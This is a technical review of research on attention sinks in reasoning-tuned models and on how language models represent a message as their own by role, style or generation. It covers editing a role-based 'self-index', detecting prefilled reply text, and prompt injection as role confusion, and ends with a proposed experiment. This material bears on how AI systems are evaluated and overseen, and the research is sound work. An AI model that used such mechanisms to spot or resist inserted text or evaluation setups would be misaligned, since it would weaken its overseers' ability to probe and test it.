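| Reasoning tag, then "Okay" | 94.6% | 81,367 |
| Empty reasoning block and blank line, then "Okay" | 92.3% | 33,724 |
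| "Okay" without an opening reasoning tag | 94.1% | 80,272 |

The word "Okay" is enough to make the model reason at length, even without the tag. Attention to "Okay" may not be the cause, since a model trained on thousands of traces that begin this way will tend to continue in the same style. Yang and colleagues didn't test what happens when later tokens can't attend to the word.

The two anchors may not be sinks in the usual sense. Yu and colleagues set the threshold for a sink at five times the average attention, which the blank line just meets and "Okay" doesn't. But Yang and colleagues average their ratios over all heads, so the anchors may be much stronger in some heads.

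Every row of the table comes from the same weights, so the anchor's position reflects how the reply begins and can't indicate how the model was trained. A comparison that ran a reasoning-tuned model with its usual template and an instruction-tuned model with a blank line would find a difference that a single model can produce when only the start of its reply changes.

Another of their results suggests that anchors do contain some information about training. DASD-4B-Thinking learned from traces that begin with "We need", and its main anchor is "We". When Yang and colleagues used "We" as a trigger in Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 82.2%, about the same as with reasoning off. So the anchor depends on the opening words of the training examples, which agrees with Gu and colleagues' finding that a fixed token near the start of every training text attracts the sink. An anchor on "Okay" might show that a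 model learned from traces starting with that word, but this is a much narrower conclusion than that the model is reasoning-tuned.

Detectors based on the size of hidden states have the same problem. In *The Tell-Tale Norm*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared answers with and without a chain of reasoning and found that hidden-state vectors were longer with reasoning, even when the weights were the same. In Qwen3 models, the gap was widest in the later layers. A researcher who compared two models, running one with reasoning and the other without, could mistake this gap for an effect of training.

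### From sink placement to training

We can infer from a model's sinks that it is reasoning-tuned only if reasoning training changes the sinks, the change is similar across models, and nothing else commonly causes the same change. The evidence partly supports the first condition and counts against the other two.

Reasoning training probably changes sinks in some models. QwQ has far fewer secondary sinks than its base model, and Phi-4 loses them. But these changes could also come from other parts of the training. Vauban summarises a study in which only about 8% of the features describing the feed-forward differences between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DeepSeek's reasoning model were related to reasoning. A change in sinks could likewise be unrelated to reasoning.

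Reasoning tuning does not consistently raise or lower the number of secondary sinks. Both reasoning-tuned 32B models have fewer than their base model. The Thinking version of Qwen3-4B has more than its base on the 500 traces but fewer on the AIME traces. There is nothing to compare in the Llama line.

Whether a model has secondary sinks depends more on its family than on its tuning. Llama 3.1 has none in its base, instruction-tuned or reasoning-tuned version, while all three versions of Qwen2.5 14B have them. Zhang, Martin and colleagues likewise found that in models that also process images, the underlying language model largely determines whether image tokens become sinks. Models built on Qwen3, Mistral and Gemma-4 had such sinks, while one built on Qwen2.5 did not. So an unknown model with no secondary sinks may simply belong to the Llama family.

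The text also matters more than tuning does. Qwen2.5-14B has 2.9 secondary sinks per AIME trace but only 0.5 per trace in the second set, almost a sixfold difference, while the three versions of this model differ by a factor of at most about 1.25. The difference between the sets may be due to length, the difficulty of the problems, or both. If each model wrote its own answer, a reasoning-tuned model would have thousands of tokens in which secondary sinks could form. An instruction-tuned model with a 200-token answer would finish long before position 1,120, where the first secondary sink appeared in DeepSeek-14B.

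The template can add or move sinks at the start of the text, as it does in DeepSeek's models and in Qwen3-8B. Pretraining sets the layer in which secondary sinks form, so the layer helps identify the model line but not the later tuning. Base models are also no longer a baseline free of reasoning data, because developers such as those of Olmo 3 include reasoning traces before post-training.

### What a classifier would have to show

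None of these studies built a classifier that predicts a model's training from its sinks. The appendix of Wong and colleagues gives an idea of how the simplest one would perform. Suppose it labels a model as reasoning-tuned if it has any secondary sinks. Nine of the models in the appendix are clearly reasoning-tuned, and five of those have secondary sinks (56%). Of the 15 models labelled "Instruct", nine have them (60%). The likelihood ratio is

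P(secondary sinks | reasoning) / P(secondary sinks | instruct) = 0.56 / 0.60 ≈ 0.93

If a model were equally likely to be reasoning-tuned or instruction-tuned, finding secondary sinks would lower the probability that it is reasoning-tuned from 50% to 48%. The exact value means little, because these models aren't a random sample and most belong to the Qwen family. But it gives no reason to think that the presence of secondary sinks helps tell the two kinds apart.

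A classifier given more features, such as the layer, position and token of every sink, would probably score much better on the same models. But with only a few dozen models from a handful of families, it could do so by memorising each family's pattern. A fair evaluation would test the classifier on whole families left out of training, and compare the results with those of a classifier given only the model's size, family and rotary base.

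The models should come in pairs with the same base, one instruction-tuned and one reasoning-tuned. If the classifier has to pick the reasoning-tuned model in each of five pairs, the chance of getting all five right by guessing is 1 in 32. More pairs from the same family would add little, because their sinks are so similar. The earlier controls for text, length and template would apply to every pair, and the texts should include both reasoning traces and ordinary answers.

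*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) shows how part of this can work for a different behaviour, a model's tendency to agree with the user. It compares Llama 3.1 8B with its instruction-tuned version on the same questions. The two share an architecture and tokenizer, so each head in one corresponds to a head in the other. The base model has no chat template and receives plain text, so the researchers also gave the instruction-tuned model the same wording inside its template. The ten strongest early heads had an average effect of 0.116 in the instruction-tuned model and 0.051 in the base model, so tuning had apparently strengthened heads that already contributed. Only the instruction-tuned model's input had the template, so a study of sinks would also need to run both models with and without it.

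Comparing released pairs of models can't fully separate the effects of reasoning training from those of other changes developers make at the same time. A controlled experiment would start from one base model and train two versions on the same questions, one with reasoning traces and one with only the answers. A third version would train on ordinary mathematical text, equal in amount to the traces, to separate the effects of reasoning from those of mathematical content and additional training. The experiment would need several runs of each version and at least one model family without secondary sinks. If only the versions trained on traces developed a particular sink pattern, and they did so in several families, sink placement would be evidence of reasoning training.

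## How models mark text as their own

A model could identify text as its own by role (the label the chat template gives the message), by style (whether the text resembles what the model would write) or by generation (whether the model is producing the text at that moment). The three usually agree, but not always. If a user pastes a model's old answer into a new question, the text has the model's style but the user's role. If a developer writes the first words of a reply and the model continues from there (prefilling), those words have the assistant's role, but the model did not generate them.

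### One text in three roles

*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* varies only the role of the message containing a text. The researchers gave 25 open-weight chat models 150 neutral descriptions of about 50 to 65 tokens, such as a list of entries in a ledger. They put each description in an assistant, a user or a system message, followed by the same user message. The models had not written the descriptions, so a model's "own" message here means one that the template labels as the assistant's.

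The researchers then measured the distances D between the hidden states of the same text in the three roles A, U and S, and calculated

R_A = D(U,S) / ((D(A,U) + D(A,S)) / 2)

with corresponding ratios for the other two roles. If the user and system versions are 1 apart and the assistant version is 4 away from both, R_A is 0.25, while the ratio for each of the other roles is 1.6. A layer carries the self-index if R_A is the smallest ratio in at least 80% of the 75 texts kept for testing. If the three roles differed only by random variation, that would happen in about a third of the texts. A model has a self-index if at least one layer after the first third of the network carries it, either on the message or at the point where the reply begins. By this rule, 13 of the 25 models have one.

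The rule considers only which ratio is smallest, so a tiny but consistent difference would pass. To find out whether the difference matters, the researchers compared the model's next-token predictions at each position in the message. They divided the divergence between the assistant version and the other two by the divergence between the user and system versions. The median result was 0.46 in models without a self-index, 1.3 in models that had one but could not report who wrote a message, and 5.1 in models that could.

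For a small difference δ between two hidden states in the last layer, the divergence between the predictions is approximately

½ · δᵀFδ

where F describes how sensitive the predictions are to each direction. Doubling the difference should quadruple the divergence, so the ratio of divergences should be about 1/R_A². The models' rank order fits this very well (a correlation of 0.94), although the ratio grows somewhat more slowly than predicted.

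In Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, the difference between the assistant version and the others was as large in the last third of the message as in the first, while the difference between the user and system versions had halved. The self-index therefore behaves like a label shared by all the tokens of a message, which a model would need to treat the message as a unit. The study doesn't show how the label reaches those tokens.

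### Recognizing a message

The researchers also asked each model who had written the message: "you", the user or the system. They counted a model as recognizing its own messages if it answered "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for assistant messages than for either of the other roles. Seven models did. Six had a self-index but did not recognize their messages, and 12 had neither. The table gives a selection, with the rate of "you" for assistant messages followed by the higher of the other two rates:

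| Model | Layers with the index on the message | "You" without reasoning | "You" with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64 of 64 | 77% / 7% | 96% / 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 25 of 36 | – | 97% / 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 of 24 | – | 78% / 0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 38 of 48 | 15% / 14% | 66% / 0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18 of 45 | – | 46% / 3% |
| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 64 of 64 | 3% / 3% | 17% / 5% |
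| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 40 of 40 | 55% / 54% | 9% / 0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 of 64 | 6% / 11% | 0% / 0% |
| Moonlight-16B-A3B | 0 of 27 | 66% / 59% | – |

The seventh model that recognized its messages, MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B, did so in its template's default mode, where it answered without written reasoning.

All seven models that recognized their own messages were among the 13 with a self-index. If the two properties were unrelated, the probability of this would be only 0.004, though that figure treats the models as independent and several come from the same developer. EXAONE is counted among the seven, although it claimed only 17% of its own messages. Moonlight, which has no index, was slightly more likely to answer "you" for the assistant version in 136 of the 150 texts, but it counts as not recognizing its messages because the average difference was only 7 points. A model without an index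 may therefore still have a weak tendency to recognize its own messages.

Reasoning helped some models use an index they already had. Without reasoning, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next answered "you" about equally often for every role, but with reasoning it answered "you" for 66% of its own messages and none of the others. Reasoning did not produce this recognition in the eight models that have a thinking mode but no index. After reasoning, they answered "you" for at most 8% of their own messages, and at most 3 percentage points more often than for other messages.

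The self-index does not identify reasoning-tuned models either. Eleven of the 19 models with a thinking mode have a self-index, and so do two of the six without a thinking mode (Microsoft's Phi-4 and IBM's Granite-4.1-30B). With so few models, that difference could easily be chance.

### Formatting as a possible cause

All seven models that recognize their own messages have templates that insert something, usually an empty reasoning block, before the text of an earlier assistant message. Three of the other six models with an index have such templates too. The index could therefore partly be a response to this formatting.

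In Qwen3.8-27B, the index largely depends on the empty block that the template adds. The researchers used a template option to leave the block out. With reasoning off, only nine of the 64 layers then carried the index on the message, all in the first fifth of the network, so the model no longer met the criterion. Its rate of "you" for its own messages fell from 79% to 10%. With reasoning on, however, 51 layers still carried the index, and the rate was 63%. The contrast with Qwen3.6-27B, which has the same architecture but no index, is also harder to interpret because that model's template doesn't add the block.

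Other models depend less on the formatting, and some don't need it. In the two gpt-oss models, the researchers blocked later tokens from attending to the two extra tokens that the template adds. The index remained, and the rate of "you" fell only from 77% to 61% in the smaller model and from 97% to 94% in the larger one. Phi-4 and Granite-4.1-30B have an index without any extra formatting. The template of Google's Gemma-4-31B also adds nothing to the model's messages, and the model still recognized them when the description came after a user's request instead of opening the conversation.

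### Editing the self-index

The researchers next tested whether the index causes the answer. In each layer, they found the eight directions along which the assistant and user versions of a text differed most. For a hidden state x, the same text's state y in the other role, and a matrix B whose columns are the eight directions, the edit is

x_new = x + (yB − xB)Bᵀ

This replaces x's values along the eight directions with those of y and leaves everything else unchanged. Removal gives an assistant message the values of the user version, and installation does the reverse. The results below are shares of the original gap between the two rates of "you", so 100% means that the edit closed the gap completely:

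| Model and mode | "You" before editing (assistant / user) | Removal | Installation | Removal along random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 80% / 4% | 100% | 65% | 2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning | 97% / 0% | 99% | 71% | 3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 77% / 0% | 99% | 60% | −6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 99% / 0% | 97% | 52% | −1% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 41% / 9% | 130% | 126% | 36% |
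| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 24% / 5% | 90% | 103% | 21% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 38% / 0% | 100% | 9% | −2% |

Removal eliminated recognition in every case, while removing random directions had little effect in the Qwen, gpt-oss and GLM models. The evidence is weaker for MiMo and EXAONE, where the original gap was small and removing random directions closed a fifth to a third of it. Installation varied widely in strength and had almost no effect in GLM-5.3-Flash, so eight directions are enough to remove that model's recognition but not to create it. With 64 directions per layer, installation became stronger in every model, but removing 64 random directions also closed as much as 68% of the gap.

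After the edits, the models still reported the last number in the message and multiplied two unrelated numbers correctly at least 93% of the time, so the edits did not make them generally worse.

In the Qwen and gpt-oss models, edits limited to certain positions or layers showed that the model reads the index mainly in the first two-thirds of its layers, at the template tokens that close the message. A sink might also form on these tokens.

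### A game that never asks who wrote what

The directions might affect only how the model answers questions about authorship. To test this, the researchers designed a number-guessing game in which the model has to act on who wrote a message without being asked who wrote it. One player, the "setter", picks a secret number, and the other guesses it. One message announces that its writer is the setter. If it is an assistant message, the model is the setter and should reply "Go ahead". If it is a user message, the model should guess a number.

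Four models passed a preliminary check that they could play the game, one of them both with and without reasoning. Most played under two versions of the instructions, which gave nine combinations of model, reasoning setting and instructions. Testing both edits on each combination produced 18 results. Thirteen showed a change in the predicted direction, and the other five showed no change. In gpt-oss-120b, the removal edit lowered the share of games in which the model acted as setter from 100% to 0%. In gpt-oss-20b, the installation edit raised that share by 56 percentage points under one version of the instructions and 72 under the other.

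In Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning, removing the self-index eliminated the model's recognition of its own messages but had no effect on the game. The model must have had another source of information about its role, possibly the role header in front of the message, which the researchers never edited. Several models therefore use the self-index as a source of information about role, but it is not always the only one.

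### When the style is familiar

The descriptions in the role experiments were neutral, so their style could not conflict with the role label. When the two do conflict, a model can represent the label and still be guided more by the style. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained probes to read the role from hidden states, using identical text under different role tags. Text in a user's style still registered mainly as user text when it was tagged as a tool's output.

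In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) tested whether Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct could recognize its own writing by style. G. showed the model one-sentence summaries of news articles inside a user message and asked whether it had written them. The probability that it answered "Me" was 0.85 to 0.88 for its own summaries and close to zero for human-written ones, with about 30 summaries of each kind. Both kinds were labeled as user text, so the model must have relied on the text itself.

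However, the model was about as confident of having written its base version's summaries as its own. It seems to recognize text that it could have written, whether or not it did. What it recognizes as its own style also depends on its instructions. G. told the model to write and judge summaries as one of 22 characters, including a librarian, a pirate and a dragon. The model claimed to have written each character's summaries most often when it was playing that character. Without such an instruction, it claimed 89% of the librarian's summaries and 5% of the pirate's.

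One explanation is that the model claims text it finds predictable. G. measured this with entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token:

H = −Σ p · log p, summed over all possible next tokens

The default assistant claimed to have written a character's text less often when its entropy on that text was much higher than the character's (a correlation of −0.81). But predictability can't be the whole explanation, because the model had very low entropy on famous texts such as the Declaration of Independence and correctly denied writing them.

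G. also shifted the model's hidden states along a direction related to entropy. A strong shift one way made the model claim nearly every summary as its own, including those written by humans, and a shift the other way made it deny nearly all of them. This changes the model's willingness to claim text more than its ability to distinguish its own. The shift had these effects when G. applied it to the tokens before the summary. When G. applied it to the summary alone, a strong shift in either direction made the model deny its own text.

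Models recognize their own text by style much less reliably on harder tasks. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked ten models which of the ten had written a text. The models were right 10.3% of the time on one set of texts and 10.9% on another, when guessing would give 10%. For the longer texts, 97.7% of the answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those families had written only 40% of the texts. When asked whether they had written a text, the models averaged 82.1% accuracy on short texts and 72.3% on long ones, below the 90% they would have scored by always answering no. It is evidently easier for a model to tell its own text from human writing than from the writing of nine other models.

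A model that answers incorrectly may still have the information it needs. *Represented but misread* (2026) makes this point about human and AI text, which models judge poorly when asked directly, with a bias that differs from model to model. The six models that have a self-index but don't recognize their own text are a similar case. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes earlier work in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct could recognize its own text while its base model did poorly, and a single vector in the residual stream could make the tuned model claim or deny authorship.

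### While the model is generating

A model processes its own tokens the same way as any others, so it has no direct signal that it is generating. It can detect only that it is in an assistant turn and that the text so far fits its own predictions.

G. and Lindsey (2026) found in *From Simulation to Enaction* that tuned models respond strongly to this combination. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, median entropy was 0.02 on its own chat replies and 1.74 on ordinary web text. An entropy of H is equivalent to choosing among about exp(H) equally likely tokens, which gives about 1.02 tokens for the chat replies and 5.7 for the web text. This difference can't be attributed to authorship alone, because chat replies and web pages also differ in format and content.

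In a second experiment, five tuned models answered the same 20 questions, and each then read all five sets of answers in assistant format. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. If one model's answers had just been easier to predict, all five would have had their lowest entropy on the same set. Llama's entropy was also lowest on its own answers when the answers appeared in a user message or without a template. The assistant format reduced it further, so role and style contribute separately.

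The base version of Llama showed no such advantage, but it was reading answers written by the tuned version. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 provides better evidence, because G. and Lindsey tested the model from each training stage on text it had written itself. The base model had practically no advantage on its own text. After training on example answers, the advantage appeared, but only in assistant messages. Training on pairs of better and worse answers extended it to user messages and plain text. Reinforcement learning increased the advantage but wasn't needed to produce it. The advantage was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion.

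Part of the mechanism seems to be surprise, which is −log p for a token to which the model had given probability p. G. and Lindsey added single tokens of varying surprise S to a text and measured how the entropy changed from H to H′. The result was roughly

(H′ − H) / H ≈ a · (S − H) / H + β

Entropy falls after a token that is less surprising than expected and rises after one that is more surprising. The factor a was similar in base and tuned models. The constant β was close to zero for web text and strongly negative for the tuned model in chat format, where entropy fell even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected. Shifting hidden states towards high or low surprise changed entropy accordingly, so the model uses this information. G. and Lindsey say they don't know how it does so, or how the model detects that a text fits its own predictions.

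The role label alone doesn't determine how a model writes. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle, 2026), models answered a question and then continued writing under a user header. Many repeated the original question or kept writing as the assistant. On school mathematics problems, Qwen3.5-27B never produced a genuine user reply when it always chose the most likely token, but it produced one 22% of the time with more random sampling.

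### Detecting inserted words

Tuned models can sometimes report that someone else wrote the start of their reply. G. and Lindsey asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to think of a food and describe it, inserted "Haggis is" as the first words of its reply, and then asked it whether the reply had been prefilled. In five such cases, the probability that it answered yes was between 0.56 and 0.99.

G. and Lindsey then replaced the stored keys and values of the user's message with those from a request to describe haggis. The probability fell below 0.01 in four cases and to 0.16 in the fifth. The replacement worked even after the model had finished its description, so the model must look back at the user's message when it makes the judgment. They interpret this as a comparison between the reply and an intention stored at the user's tokens. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026)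 likewise reports that models check what they produced against earlier intentions. But the replaced keys and values also carry the content of the question, so the model may have detected only that a description of haggis fits a question about haggis, which doesn't require a stored intention.

This judgment and the drop in entropy come from different mechanisms. When G. and Lindsey applied only the part of the replacement that lay in the directions for entropy and surprise, the answer did not change. The remaining part had the same effect as the whole replacement.

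Newer models show the same split between reporting and reacting. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text that contradicted a model's usual preferences, such as an argument for blockbuster games when the model normally preferred indie games. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, with no false positives. An unfamiliar style mainly made models more likely to report an insertion, while an unfamiliar preference mainly made them return to their usual answer. Models rarely mentioned inserted text unless asked. They also relied on cues unrelated to authorship, including leftover formatting tags and whether the task had succeeded.

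### Role labels and attention

Role labels also change where attention goes. In *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) asked instruction-tuned models to find a sentence hidden in a long text, with and without the chat template. In all the models, the template reduced attention to the user's text and increased attention to the opening words of the reply. Most models also found the sentence less often with the template.

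The researchers measured attention in one middle-layer head, which they chose because it gave the user's text the most attention without the template. A head chosen that way is likely to give the text less attention under any other condition, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Shifting attention back to the user's text recovered about 31% of the lost accuracy in the 7B chat version of Llama 2 and 45% in the 13B version. The researchers used the shift strength that worked best on this same test, so both figures may be too high.

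None of the studies of role, style or generation computed a sink score or looked for massive activations. Wang, Bai and colleagues come closest by reporting the attention their chosen head gives to the BOS token. They exclude the template's tokens and rescale the remaining attention, so a sink on a role marker would not appear in their results. But such a sink couldn't explain the shift by itself, because it would take attention from the user's text and the reply in equal proportion.

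## Whether sinks show that models treat their own text as external input

The idea that sinks show models treat their own text as external input is a hypothesis that nobody appears to have published or tested. The nearest published conjecture, in *Attention Sinks*, is that the sinks of reasoning models may fall on meaningful boundaries and divide the content into segments. That conjecture does not distinguish segments by who wrote them.

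The argument for the hypothesis has three premises:

1. A sink marks the place where a new input begins.
2. Some models place sinks inside text they generated themselves.
3. A model processes the text after such a sink as input from outside.

The conclusion follows only if "input" means the same thing throughout. In one sense, all of a model's own text is input. *KVCache Cache in the Wild* (2025) explains that each step of generation takes the prompt and all the tokens generated so far, and that the next turn of a conversation feeds earlier replies back in with the user's new message. Because this is true of every chat model, with or without sinks, sinks could support only the narrower claim that the model processes its own text as it would process the same text in a user's message or a tool's output.

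### Sampled and supplied tokens

A model processes a conversation in two phases. In prefill (not to be confused with prefilling a reply), it reads the whole prompt and stores the keys and values. In decoding, it generates one token at a time and adds each token's keys and values to the cache. The two phases look different enough that they might leave different traces, but in a standard decoder they don't. The hidden state of token t after layer l is

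h(t, l) = F(h(1, l−1), …, h(t, l−1))

where F stands for the fixed operations of layer l. Before the first layer, a token's vector depends only on which token it is and, in some models, on its position. After the first layer, its state therefore depends only on the tokens up to t and their positions, and the same holds for every later layer. Nothing in the calculation records whether the model sampled a token or someone else supplied it.

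Li and Pandey (2026) prove in *InferScale* that a model gives the same next-token probabilities whether it processes a prefix and query together or processes the prefix first, stores its keys and values, and then processes the query. This holds if the weights, positions, attention mask and position encoding are the same in both cases, and all operations outside attention work on each token separately.

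Suppose a model answers "What is 17 times 3?" with the trace "17 times 3 is 51". A developer starts a new run with the same question and inserts the same trace after the same opening tag. Both runs have the same hidden states and the same sinks, although the model generated the trace in only one of them. If a user pastes the trace into a question, the hidden states can change because the tokens before the trace are different.

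In terms of probabilities,

P(sinks | text, author) = P(sinks | text)

where "text" includes the template's markers. Sinks can therefore reveal the author only to the extent that the text does. They can respond to role markers, wording, punctuation and position, but not to the act of generation.

Many animals have a signal that registers their own actions. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* gives the example of a singing cricket, whose nervous system suppresses the response to its own chirps. The closest equivalent in a language model is surprise. But the model makes the same prediction when it reads the same text supplied by someone else, so low surprise shows only that a token was predictable, not that the model wrote it.

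In one of G.'s tests, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct usually recognized its own summaries when G. had sampled them at temperatures up to 1. At temperatures of 2.5 or more, which make the choice of tokens much more random, its confidence that the summaries were its own fell sharply. The model had generated those summaries too, but they no longer resembled its usual writing.

### Exceptions to the equivalence

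The equivalence holds in exact arithmetic, but real computers round their results. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely token, and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". They differed because the number of requests that the server processed together varied, which changed the order of additions and therefore the rounding.

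When Thinking Machines fixed the order, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate training experiment, the researchers also made the calculations match exactly between sampling a text and reading it again. The divergence between the two sets of predictions was then zero, compared with about 0.001 in a run without this change. This experiment tests the equivalence directly and shows that the usual differences come from the software.

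Rounding can matter more in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many feed-forward blocks, called experts. *Miles v0.1* (2026) gives an example of a token that goes to experts 2 and 7 during sampling but to experts 2 and 8 when the training software rereads it. Such a switch might create or remove a weak sink. It could also happen between two readings of a text the model never generated, so it would be poor evidence that the model wrote the text.

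Compressed caches can introduce a more systematic difference. *A Masked Future Is Not a Hidden Future* (2026) describes a cache that stores keys and values as 8-bit numbers. With this cache, prefill and decoding use different representations of the same tokens, so their outputs may differ. A study of sinks can avoid this problem by turning compression off.

Some systems save time by reusing stored keys and values after the text before them has changed. *RelayCaching* (2026) reports that the stored keys of generated text remain close to recomputed ones, while the values point in somewhat different directions. These differences can affect answers. In Li and Pandey's tests on Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was 63.3% when the model processed 50 retrieved facts together and 53.8% when it used keys and values computed for each fact alone. Keys and values reused in a new context carry information about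 text that the model can no longer access, and a sink could depend on that information.

G. and Lindsey used such a mismatch to make Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct report that someone had prefilled an answer it had written itself. Reversing the haggis test described earlier, they let the model describe a food of its own choice and then replaced the stored request with one about haggis. The method worked for all eight topics they tried, though not at every point in the reply. Evidently, the model's report depended on whether the answer fitted the stored request, and the model had no separate record of having generated it.

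The same text gives the same result whether the model sampled it or a user supplied it, even in a model with recurrent layers, because those layers compute the running state they pass along from the tokens. An exception would be a model that passes a hidden vector from one step to the next without turning it into a token, because a reader could not reconstruct that vector from the text.

Diffusion language models are another exception. They start with masked positions and fill them in over several steps. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes sinks that move during this process and often fall on mask tokens or white space. Masks are present only while the text is unfinished, so a sink on a mask could show that generation is under way.

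### Sinks as markers of new input

The first premise has some support. The main sink is usually at the start of the input, and an end-of-sequence token in the middle of a text can become a strong sink. But Gu and colleagues also found first-token sinks in strings of random tokens, so the input doesn't have to be meaningful for a sink to form.

To infer a new input from a sink, we also need to know how often sinks occur where no new input begins. The traces that Wong and colleagues used are a good test because each is one continuous text by one model, so no new input begins inside it. DeepSeek-14B still averaged 2.5 secondary sinks per trace.

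If a conversation were about as long as one of these traces and had ten message boundaries, each with a sink, 10 of 12.5 sinks in DeepSeek-14B, or 80%, would mark a real boundary. In Qwen3-32B, which had about 1,124 secondary sinks per trace, the share would be less than 1%. The assumption that every boundary has a sink is generous, because nobody has measured how often role markers deep in a conversation become sinks.

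Many of these sinks are also digits, and it is hard to see why a model would treat a digit in a mathematical solution as the start of a new message.

### Sinks inside generated text

The second premise is true, since DeepSeek-14B had secondary sinks in traces it had written. Wong and colleagues counted these sinks by feeding the finished traces back into the model, which is a valid method because the model processes sampled and supplied tokens in the same way.

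The same traces produced about as many secondary sinks in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-14B, neither of which had written the traces. Wong and colleagues also observed secondary sinks in natural text that no model had generated. These results suggest that sinks depend on the text, not on who wrote it.

This is an inference, because the comparison didn't vary the author. The three models also have the same base, so they probably share many triggers. The weights of the model reading the text matter too, since Llama 3.1 8B had no secondary sinks in these traces.

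A proper test of authorship needs texts by both models. Let N(r,w) be the number of sinks that reader r has in texts by writer w. For DeepSeek (D) and Qwen (Q), the average effect of reading one's own text is

own-text effect = ([N(D,D) − N(D,Q)] + [N(Q,Q) − N(Q,D)]) / 2

Wong and colleagues report that DeepSeek's traces produced 75 sinks in DeepSeek (N(D,D)) and 94 in the instruction-tuned Qwen model (N(Q,D)). Suppose Qwen's own traces produced 60 sinks in DeepSeek and 79 in Qwen. Both models would then have 15 more sinks in DeepSeek's text than in Qwen's, so the own-text effect would be (15 − 15) / 2 = 0. DeepSeek's extra sinks in its own text would come from more triggers in that text, not from authorship.

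### Processing the text after a sink

No direct evidence supports the third premise. Wong and colleagues leave open whether secondary sinks affect the generated text, and these sinks have short value vectors, so they add little to later tokens. If sinks instead bias heads towards nearby text, as *Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks* proposes, that bias would not give a model information about where a text came from either.

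The self-index is a different kind of mark, which depends on the role the template assigns. Both gpt-oss models have one, even though each of their attention heads has a learned substitute for a sink. Models may therefore not need sink tokens to mark authorship.

This too is only an inference. Even with the substitute, gpt-oss keeps a first-token sink in its middle layers, and nobody has checked whether its role markers are sinks. The inference is somewhat stronger because the self-index survived when researchers blocked attention to the template's two extra tokens. A sink on either token could not have maintained the index, but one elsewhere in the role header still could have.

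Tuned models also seem to process their own writing differently from other text, contrary to the hypothesis. G. and Lindsey gave a tuned Llama model conversations in which the assistant's replies were either its own or a small Qwen model's. The format was the same in both cases, but the hidden-state directions that tracked entropy and surprise were almost unrelated. The difference may come from style or content, because the replies also differed. Still, a model that treated all its own text as external should show a smaller difference.

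Models sometimes deny having written their own text. In tests by Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 answered "not me" for nearly all the coding transcripts it saw, including most of its own successful ones. This looks more like a general tendency to deny authorship of such transcripts than a judgment about each one. Removing leftover formatting tags from GPT-5.2's messages also substantially changed how often models identified the messages as their own.

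### A decisive experiment

An experiment could test all three premises by varying the author, the assigned role and the punctuation independently. Two models would answer the same questions, and each would then read both sets of answers. Each answer would appear as both an assistant message and a user message, with either a line break or a comma near the middle. Combining the two authors, two roles and two punctuation marks gives eight versions of the test for each reading model.

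Several details need to match:

- The researchers should reuse the exact tokens that the models generated. Turning the answer into text and back can split words differently.
- The answers should have the same length, and the text before them should put them at the same positions in both roles.
- The template should add no empty reasoning block or other formatting to only one of the roles.
- The researchers should report results both for all answers and for pairs that the reading model finds about equally predictable. Predictability is a likely cue to authorship, so matching it may remove a real effect.

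The researchers would first record where sinks form, computing the sink score separately within each message. They would then measure whether the text after a sink looks more like the model's own message or a user's. For a token with hidden state x, let a be its state when the answer is an assistant message and u its state when the answer is a user message. The position between the two is

m = (x − u) · (a − u) / |a − u|²

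An unedited assistant message has m = 1 and an unedited user message has m = 0. If a and u are 4 units apart and an edit moves the assistant version 1 unit straight towards u, m falls to 0.75. The researchers could restrict the calculation to the few directions that carry the self-index, so that unrelated changes affect m less.

The main intervention is to remove or move the sink without changing the text. In models that process images, Zhang, Martin and colleagues removed sinks by deleting one direction from their keys, and created sinks by writing that direction onto the keys of other image tokens. For a key k and a sink direction s of length 1, removal is

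k_new = k − (k · s) s

The attention score for a query q then falls by (k · s)(q · s) / √d. With k · s = 9, q · s = 10 and d = 128, it falls by about 8, which divides the token's weight relative to the others by about 2,800. In models with rotary position encoding, the edit should come before the rotation, so the same direction works at every position.

The researchers would remove the sink at the line break in one condition and write a new one onto a word in the middle of a sentence in another. The three main accounts predict different results:

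| Change | Sinks mark external input | Sinks label segments, whatever their source | Sinks are no-ops triggered by the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer, different role | More sinks in the user message | No consistent change | No consistent change |
| Remove the sink after a line break in an assistant message | m rises in the text after it | The two halves attend more to each other; m stays the same | Neither changes much |
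| Write a sink into the middle of a sentence in an assistant message | m falls after the new sink | The text after it forms a new group; m stays the same | Neither changes much |
| Replace the line break with a comma | The sink and the external treatment both disappear | The sink and the grouping both disappear | The sink may disappear, with no effect on source or grouping |

The first column applies only if a sink in the model's own text has already made that text look partly external. To detect this, both reference states (a and u) should come from versions of the answer without the sink. If m is 1 in the original text, the sink hasn't made the text look external, so removing the sink has no such effect to undo.

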